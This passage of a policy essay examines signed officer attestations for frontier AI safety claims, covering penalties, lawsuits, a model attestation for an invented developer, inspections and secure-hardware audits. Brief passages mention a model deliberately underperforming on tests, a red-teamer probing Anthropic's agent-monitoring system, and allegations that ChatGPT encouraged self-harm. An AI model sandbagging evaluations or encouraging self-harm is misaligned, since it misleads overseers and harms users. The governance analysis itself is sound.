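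An attestation therefore needs defined terms. If an officer signs that a model has "robust safeguards", an investigator will have as much trouble proving the claim false as the investors had with "fully driverless". "Below CB-2" is better because Anthropic has published a definition, but Anthropic wrote that definition itself and parts of it require judgment. SAE's levels came from outside Cruise, so Cruise could not reinterpret them after the accident. OpenAI could come closer to reinterpreting its own terms when critics accused it of breaking its framework, because it had no definitive measure of "long-range autonomy".

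The terms in procedural claims are the easiest to define. A law could define what counts as a trial, a day of testing or the released version, and an investigator could then check an attestation against logs.

Only officials could check the confidential risk summaries that California and New York require against what the developer tells the public. Outsiders can compare a transparency report with an executive's speeches. Pao and colleagues give an example in which a report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models, but the chief executive tells investors that the system covers everything customers build with those models. They advise companies to watch for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which turn a general reassurance into a testable claim.

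### What would it cost?

The possible penalties depend on where the developer made the statement and who relied on it.

| Law | Statements it could reach | Maximum or usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A large developer's materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | False statements in the documents it would require | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
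| EU AI Act | Misleading answers to the European Commission, among other breaches | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Securities law | Misleading statements to investors | Compensation for investors' losses, or penalties sought by the regulator |
| State consumer law | Deceptive statements to customers or the public | Civil penalties and court orders, and in some cases repayment of profits |

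Even the smallest developer that counts as large under SB 53, with annual revenue just above $500 million, earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion earns that much in about 53 minutes, and its maximum EU fine would be about $300 million.

The deterrent is weaker still because a false attestation may go undetected. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $500 million could check a doubtful test result by delaying a launch for a week, and that the delay would cost it a tenth of that week's revenue, or about $960,000. If the company put the chance of detection at one in ten, a $1 million fine for skipping the check would have an expected cost of only $100,000. The fine would have to be about $9.6 million to match the cost of the delay. A scandal could cost the company much more than the fine, but it might expect a scandal whether or not anyone had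 signed an attestation.

The federal bill would count each day of a violation separately. If a court treated a false report as a new violation for every day it stayed uncorrected, a company that waited eleven months to correct it, as MORSECORP did, could owe more than $300 million. That would give the company a strong reason to correct known mistakes, but under the bill's "knowingly" standard it would still have little reason to look for others.

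Securities law can produce large awards, but it protects investors, who must show that a false statement cost them money. A false biological finding might never affect the share price. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

### Has anyone been punished?

California's suit against OpenAI is the closest thing to a case about a false attestation. The state says OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has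 since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit concerns how OpenAI contained and monitored its tests, not whether it reported their results accurately. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. These laws may offer the state stronger remedies, since a $1 million fine under SB 53 would not make OpenAI change how it tests models.

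The state's case would be simpler if an officer had signed a specific statement before the attack, such as "staff review every alert from this test within an hour." Without one, the state has to persuade a judge that general assurances were misleading. OpenAI could argue that words like "robust" are too vague to be false, much as the court in the Cruise case thought "fully driverless" was too loose to support a claim.

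At least eight other states had also sued OpenAI by mid-November, the Associated Press reported, but over ChatGPT as a consumer product. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while it encouraged self-harm and violence. These suits could establish how courts treat broad promises of safety, but they do not depend on a capability threshold or a test for catastrophic risk.

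### Would developers say less?

Lawyers already advise AI companies to be less specific. Pao and colleagues say plain, non-technical language is safer in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. They also note that courts often dismiss general safety claims as *puffery*, promotional talk that nobody should take literally. A company following this advice would replace "below CB-2 after 21 days of testing" with "we take biological risk seriously", which gives readers no information.

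Supporters of attestation can answer that if a law prescribed what the statement must contain, leaving out the number of testing days would itself be a breach. Excusing honest and reasonable mistakes, as SB 53 does, would also make it less risky for developers to be specific.

This answer is convincing for claims about procedures and results. It is weaker for the conclusions developers draw from them, which the First Amendment may prevent a government from compelling. It is also weaker for the detail that some developers publish voluntarily. Anthropic's long risk reports give critics far more to attack than a competitor's two-page summary. A law that punished errors in both but required only the summary could lead Anthropic to publish less. Outsiders would then lose some of the material they have used to find errors.

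### Who takes the blame?

A company could also appoint a signer it was willing to lose. The head of safety might sign under pressure from a chief executive who had already announced the release date, and then take the blame when the model proved dangerous.

Similar pressure may have existed at OpenAI. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from twenty House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to a New York Times report cited in the letter. If one of those employees had been the designated signer, she would have been responsible for tests whose schedule she did not control.

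The best protection is to require a signature from someone who can stop the release, usually the chief executive, and to keep the company liable too. A chief executive may then demand signed statements from the people below her, which would put some of the pressure back on the evaluators. But she could not easily claim that someone else decided to release the model.

California law also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. This would help an evaluator who refused to sign a statement she knew to be false. It would help much less if she only thought the tests were too weak, because she might not be able to show that signing would have been illegal.

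Executives can face personal claims without signing anything. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused in the state. Prosecutors in such a case have to use emails and meetings to reconstruct what the executive knew. An attestation would make the executive's responsibility clearer and give one who had asked the right questions a way to prove having done so.

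### Can the signature protect the company?

After an accident, a developer could show the court a signed statement and argue that it had done everything the law asked. A jury might give the statement too much weight, especially if the victims had no access to the test records, and the signature would then have made it harder to hold the company responsible.

This is partly how a reasonable-grounds standard is supposed to work. A company that tested its model thoroughly should have a stronger defence in court than one that did not, and that prospect may persuade it to pay for better tests. The signature becomes a problem when a court accepts it instead of evidence about those tests.

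An attestation also gives the victims' lawyers evidence. If the officer declared that testers had worked for five days, the company cannot later say it thought they had worked for a month. The lawyers can ask for the file that supports each sentence and question the officer about what she read. In the Cruise case, the reports the company had to give regulators helped investors challenge its public story.

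The statute largely determines how much a signed attestation protects the developer. If the law presumed that a developer with a signed attestation had taken reasonable care, victims would have to disprove this using records the developer controls. If it treated the signature only as evidence that an officer had made a claim, the developer would still have to show that the officer had good grounds for it.

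## How could an attestation requirement be written now?

A legislature could write a workable attestation requirement without waiting for auditors or agreed tests. Officers would attest to what the company tested and what the results were, and they would disclose the evidence behind any conclusion about what the model can do. They should not have to certify that the model is safe, because nobody can currently know that. The law would also need some outside checks on the records and a rule for when audits take over.

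### Three designs

| Design | What the officer signs | What the public gets | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records attestation | The report lists every relevant test and gives the results accurately | A dated account that investigators can compare with logs | Staff time to collect and check records | The developer runs weak tests and reports them truthfully |
| Reasoned-belief attestation | The same, plus a belief that the model is below a threshold, with reasons | The developer's own conclusion and evidence that outsiders can dispute | Longer testing, some disclosure of methods, and more liability | The reasons are vague, or the developer drops the conclusion |
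| Safety certificate | The model is safe to release | A yes-or-no answer | Possible delay to every release, and heavy personal liability | Officers refuse to sign, define "safe" loosely, or sign for something they cannot know |

A **records attestation** would be the easiest to add to existing law, since developers already publish reports that an officer could sign. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that transparency alone is insufficient. A signature would not fix this weakness if the developer still chose its own tests. A legislature could at least prescribe what the report must contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that some of the information STREAM recommends was missing from every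 report it compared. An officer who had to complete such a checklist could not leave out the section on elicitation, but could still complete it truthfully for a poor test.

A **reasoned-belief attestation** resembles the proposal in Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* that developers defend the assumptions behind their tests, although the paper does not rely on an officer's signature. Barnett and Thiergart think that if a developer can't defend those assumptions, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond its performance on the tests. A drafter could require an officer who cannot defend the assumptions to sign only for the records. This would be milder than the halt to development that Barnett and Thiergart want.

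Seth and Sankarapu propose that legal texts limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry. An attestation law could follow this proposal by barring officers from claiming, on behavioural evidence alone, that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. Many claims that a model is below a threshold would be fragile in this sense, though they may still be true. Disclosing the evidence would let readers see how fragile they are.

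The First Amendment may prevent a law from requiring a developer to state its conclusion, and a cautious developer might then omit it. The law could instead tie disclosure to the developer's conduct. If a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards above a threshold and the developer releases a model without them, it would have to disclose the test evidence behind that decision.

A **safety certificate** has a partial precedent in the California Legislature's early drafts of SB 1047. Under one draft, a developer whose model lacked a "positive safety determination" would have needed the ability to shut the model down fully, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior would have certified compliance every year. Another draft replaced the determination with a "limited duty exemption" and kept the yearly certification, under penalty of perjury. An officer can check whether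 her company has complied with a list of duties, but she has no comparable way to check that a model is safe.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes personal certification together with independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It objects that developers report on capabilities, evaluations and readiness for release without outside verification or personal liability. The paper would also require companies to disclose human-like design features and forbid them from shifting blame onto an AI system by treating it as a legal person. Personal certification makes more sense with these other measures than alone, because without the auditors, an officer certifying that a model was ready for release would have only her own staff's judgment to rely on.

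A government can also get some of the benefit of a safety certificate without requiring one. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft bill that would let the government block a release that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill's thresholds are much the same as the FRONTIER Act's. No officer would have to swear that the model was safe, but the power would only help if the government recognised the danger in time.

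The reasoned-belief attestation seems the best of the three, provided that the officer can sign only for the records when the company has no conclusion it can defend. It gives readers the company's conclusion without forcing anyone to invent one.

### A model attestation

Suppose that a developer called Osier AI is about to release a model called Osier-4. Both are invented. Osier's framework has a biological threshold, B-2, based on twelve expert tasks. A model reaches B-2 if it can complete any one of them in at least half of its attempts. The attestation might read:

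1. **Model.** This attestation covers Osier-4, build 4.0.7, whose weights have the digital fingerprint in Annex A. We tested this build with its safety filters switched off. Customers will use it with the filters on.
2. **Tests.** We ran the twelve tasks in the protocol that we published on 11 January 2027. We made 25 attempts at each task, 300 in all. We ran no other test of this ability on this build.
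3. **Elicitation.** Four testers worked for 21 days, using the prompts and software tools in Annex B. They did not give the model extra training for these tasks.
4. **Results.** The model completed 3 of the 300 attempts. All three were on task 7, where its success rate was 12% (95% confidence interval 3% to 31%).
5. **Known faults.** Our software cut off 14 answers. We repeated those attempts, and the results include the repeats. We know of no other fault that could change a result.
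6. **Dissent.** One of our seven evaluators believes that the model has reached B-2. Annex C gives her reasons in her own words.
7. **Conclusion.** After reasonable inquiry, I believe that Osier-4 is below B-2. Annex D states and defends the assumptions behind this belief.
8. **What would change the conclusion.** We will repeat the tests if a new method raises the success rate on any task above 25%, and withdraw the conclusion if the rate reaches 50%. We will correct any false statement here within seven days of discovering it.
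9. **Expiry.** This attestation expires on 31 August 2027, or when we substantially modify the model, whichever comes first.
10. **Records.** We will keep the tested build, transcripts, grades, logs and dissenting statements until five years after we withdraw the model.

The fingerprint in the **model** clause is a short code computed from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters a single weight. An investigator can use it to confirm that Osier tested the build it released. The sentence about filters is included because *STREAM (ChemBio)* criticises developers for reporting results only for models with safeguards already applied.

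The last sentence of the clause on **tests** matters most because, without it, Osier could run five sets of tests and report only the most reassuring one. Publishing the protocol in advance makes it harder to change the pass mark after seeing the results. The protocol should also state the graders' qualifications and the scoring rules. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists both among the things readers need to assess a claim of low risk, and finds that developers typically describe their methods vaguely and use only internal testers.

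The **elicitation** clause discloses that Osier did not test what someone could do by stealing the weights and training the model further on biology. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that testers may need to fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training to justify a claim about misuse, but Osier's testers could do neither. An officer who noticed this while filling in the clause could order another week of testing before she signed.

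Osier had to report its **results** by task because the overall figure is misleading. The overall success rate is 1% (three in 300 attempts), but the rate on task 7 is 12%. At that rate, someone making 20 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A reader could reasonably conclude that Osier had set its 50% threshold too high, even though the officer's statement was well founded under the company's own definition. The clause also lacks a human comparison, another omission that *STREAM (ChemBio)* criticises. A 12% success rate would be more worrying if trained biologists never completed task 7 than if they usually did.

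The clause on **known faults** requires the officer to ask what went wrong and what her staff did about it. The **dissent** clause has the evaluator write her own reasons for disagreeing, so that her manager can't reduce them to "some team members expressed concerns". The evaluator should be able to withhold her name from the public version.

For the conclusion, Annex D would set out the case for Barnett and Thiergart's three assumptions (about threats, test tasks and elicitation) as they apply to Osier-4. Barnett and Thiergart would exempt from publication anything that might show malicious actors a new way to cause harm, and officials could read that part in confidence.

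Few developers now tell readers **what would change the conclusion**. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that they do, but adds that the statement need not be a binding promise, because developers should revise their interpretations as they learn more. A law could let Osier change its 25% and 50% figures if it published the change and the reason. The seven-day deadline for corrections comes from the FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill that would give an IVO seven days to file a new report after determining that an earlier finding was no longer valid.

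The six-month expiry date matches the longest gap that the bill would allow between an IVO's reports. Osier could renew the attestation by repeating its tests with the best methods then available. Otherwise, the record of the February tests would still be accurate, but nobody could cite the conclusion as current. The attestation should never cover the next model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a forecast about future models needs further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear far enough ahead of a dangerous ability for testers to catch them. They don't think anyone can robustly justify that assumption.

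Expiry would have little effect on a model whose weights Osier had published for anyone to download. Even if the officer withdrew her conclusion, the company could not recall the copies people already had.

The **records** clause copies the House bill's rule for reports on whether a developer has followed its framework. Developers would keep these reports while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Osier would also keep the tested build, because an investigator can't repeat a test on a model that no longer exists.

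The FRONTIER Act requires a transparency report by the day a model is deployed. An opinion article in Accounting Today overlooks this report when it complains that the act responds to problems only after somebody has discovered them. But nobody has to sign the report, and an attestation like Osier's would give the signer a reason to look for problems before the model came out.

### Who signs which claim?

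The head of evaluations should sign the first six clauses, because she can check them against records. The chief executive should sign the conclusion, because she can stop the release. The chief executive would also be responsible for corrections and renewal.

Directors are badly placed to judge whether a model is below B-2, but they can sign a statement that they received the attestation, including the dissent, before they approved the release. This would record their decision and the information they had, without making them swear that the remaining danger was acceptable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar chain of responsibility for outside evaluators' findings. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such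 as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The executive would need supporting sign-offs from the people below her. Finance chiefs often collect such statements, known as *sub-certifications*, from their managers before they certify the accounts. At Osier, the process could work as follows:

1. The engineer who prepared the build signs for its fingerprint and settings.
2. The testers sign for the number of attempts, the methods they used and any faults they saw.
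3. The graders sign for the grades and list the answers they found hard to judge.
4. Each evaluator either signs that she has no undisclosed disagreement or writes a dissent.
5. The head of evaluations follows up every exception, then signs her clauses and passes the whole file to the executive.

Each statement should go into a log that managers can add to but cannot edit. Contractors should sign statements too, since they often do the red-teaming. Junior staff should face penalties only for statements they know are false, or they will hedge every answer.

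Sub-certifications can also help an executive avoid responsibility. In a comment letter to the SEC, Madden (2026) recalls that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act many executives delegated the work and then relied on "plausible deniability". This is one person's account, but it describes a danger for AI attestations too. A chief executive could present forty sign-offs from her staff as proof of reasonable inquiry without having read any of them. The law should therefore treat the sign-offs as evidence of inquiry but still require her to show what she did about the exceptions.

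### Checking part of the work

Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone cannot solve the verification problem, because many important details take expertise to interpret and should stay confidential. A full audit would address this, but smaller checks could verify some of the same things with far fewer people.

**Random inspection** would let an official choose a few attestations each year and ask for the files behind them. Suppose Osier's graders had wrongly marked 15 of the 300 attempts as failures. An inspector who read 54 transcripts at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 15, though she would need to know enough biology to recognise the mistake.

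Inspection would also allow smaller fines to deter companies. If the company that could save $960,000 by skipping a check had a one-in-two chance of getting caught, the fine needed to deter it would fall from $9.6 million to $1.9 million.

Inspectors would have to arrive with little warning, or a company could tidy its files first. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced visits among their options for embedded assessments, and note that on-site assessments are already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. As an example of how much a small team can find, they cite a METR employee who spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An inspector reading old records might find less, because METR was testing live systems.

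**A government re-run** would check the results more directly. Government testers would take the fingerprinted build, repeat a few of Osier's tasks and compare the scores. Some of the groundwork exists, since the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models in August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but licensed IVOs would do the work, so the power would be of little use until some exist. Developers' own policies don't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic half marks on replication because the company promises to publish key materials but does not require outsiders to repeat its tests.

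The law would have to specify in advance how large a difference between the developer's results and the government's matters. If government testers got 9 successes in 25 attempts at task 7 where Osier had got 3, they should make more attempts before accusing anyone, because a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If they got a higher score by using a better method, Osier's original report could still be accurate, although its conclusion might need to change.

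### What can secure hardware prove?

Developers don't want to hand over their models, and testers don't want developers to see confidential questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed and encrypted part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Here "attestation" means a signature made by a chip, which is different from an officer's statement. The method works in six steps:

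1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test software and the questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up from published software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a record of the software and the key, using a secret that nobody can extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check that the signature comes from a real chip running the published software. The developer then encrypts its model for the sealed environment, and the auditor does the same with the test.
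4. The sealed environment decrypts both, runs the test and produces one overall score.
5. The chip signs a record that links the fingerprints of the model, the test software and the questions to the score. The record goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model in another sealed environment, she can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

The signed record proves which model took which test and what score it got. Osier could not have swapped in a weaker model, altered the questions or edited the score. The method would also catch honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong build, without an inspector and without revealing the model or the questions.

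Users still have to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype, and researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' hardware so people can choose which proof to believe, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model.

The prototype was also slow and expensive. It ran a small open model, a version of Llama 3.1, on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it would cost on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference came from using general-purpose processors, and the sealed environment roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable graphics processors could reduce the total to about five times the normal cost.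 But they noted in 2025 that secure environments could not yet spread a model across several graphics processors, which the largest models require.

The model was compressed to fit into memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed. A drop like this would be a serious problem in a test for dangerous abilities. The hardware can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. A developer could therefore publish a valid proof of a score that understated the danger.

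Even a perfect version of the method could not show that the test was good. The fingerprint identifies the questions but does not show whether they were too easy or irrelevant. If the grading software marked every cut-off answer as a failure, the chip would sign the resulting low score. It would also sign the score of a model that had deliberately underperformed, or one whose capabilities the testers had barely tried to elicit. The method suits automated tests, but the most important evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1 came from human red-teamers.

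The partial checks would find different faults in an attestation like Osier's.

| Possible fault | Random inspection | Government re-run | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osier tested a different build from the one it released | Yes, if the logs include fingerprints | Yes, if testers receive the released build | Yes |
| Graders marked successes as failures | Probably, with a large enough sample | Probably, if testers grade the answers themselves | No |
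| A manager left out a dissent | Only if the inspector interviews staff | No | No |
| Elicitation was too weak | Only if the inspector is an expert | Only if testers try better methods | No |
| The twelve tasks were a poor substitute for real weapons work | Only if the inspector is an expert | No | No |

These checks would be most useful for procedural and result claims. Experts reading Annex D would largely have to assess the reasoning behind the capability claim themselves.

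### When should the interim end?

An attestation law should set a date after which a developer can no longer rely on its own signature alone. If the law instead requires attestations "until independent audits are available," they could remain the only safeguard for decades. The law can keep requiring the signature after that date, since auditors normally want a signed statement from the client.

**A fixed date** gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people, because they know when demand will arrive. Illinois has chosen this approach. Its SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), and will require large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. The risk is that auditors won't be ready by the date and the legislature will postpone it. Small American companies, for example, got repeated delays to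 the audit of their financial controls, then a permanent exemption.

A deadline also needs a penalty for missing it. In early December 2026, the companies behind the White House Accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The auditors could therefore start work before the companies have standards to audit. The accord is voluntary, so the companies could miss both dates without breaking any law.

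**A capacity trigger** starts the audit duty when enough auditors exist, as the FRONTIER Act would do for IVO assessments. This avoids requiring audits before there are enough auditors to do them, but it can become circular, since few firms will train auditors whom nobody has to hire. An official who disliked the duty could also delay it indefinitely by licensing nobody. Section 7 of the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many licensed IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand, but the bill does not tie the trigger to that report. If Congress did so, the official who grants the licences would no longer decide when the duty starts.

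The bill's thresholds could weaken the trigger too. The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the revenue and spending thresholds that make a developer "very large". If they rose far enough, a developer could escape the assessments even after plenty of IVOs were available.

**A review with no end date** would require an agency or expert panel to report every year or two on whether audits were ready. This is the most flexible rule and the most likely to make temporary attestations permanent. Even if the panel recommended audits every time, attestations would continue until somebody acted. Developers would have little reason to press for a change that cost them more, and legislators could leave attestations in place without publicly voting against audits.

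A fixed date for requiring outside audits, with limited exceptions, seems the best choice. A law could set the date at, say, 1 January 2029, and allow it to be moved earlier after a favourable report from the Government Accountability Office, but never later. A developer could get a six-month extension by showing that every licensed audit firm had turned it down. It would have to pay for government inspections during the extension, so that waiting would not be cheaper than an audit.

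The first audits should cover procedural and result claims, because auditors could soon have usable criteria for them. Audits of capability claims might need a later date, and a legislature would have to guess when the science would be ready. It might set that date too early, but its members would at least have to vote to extend it.
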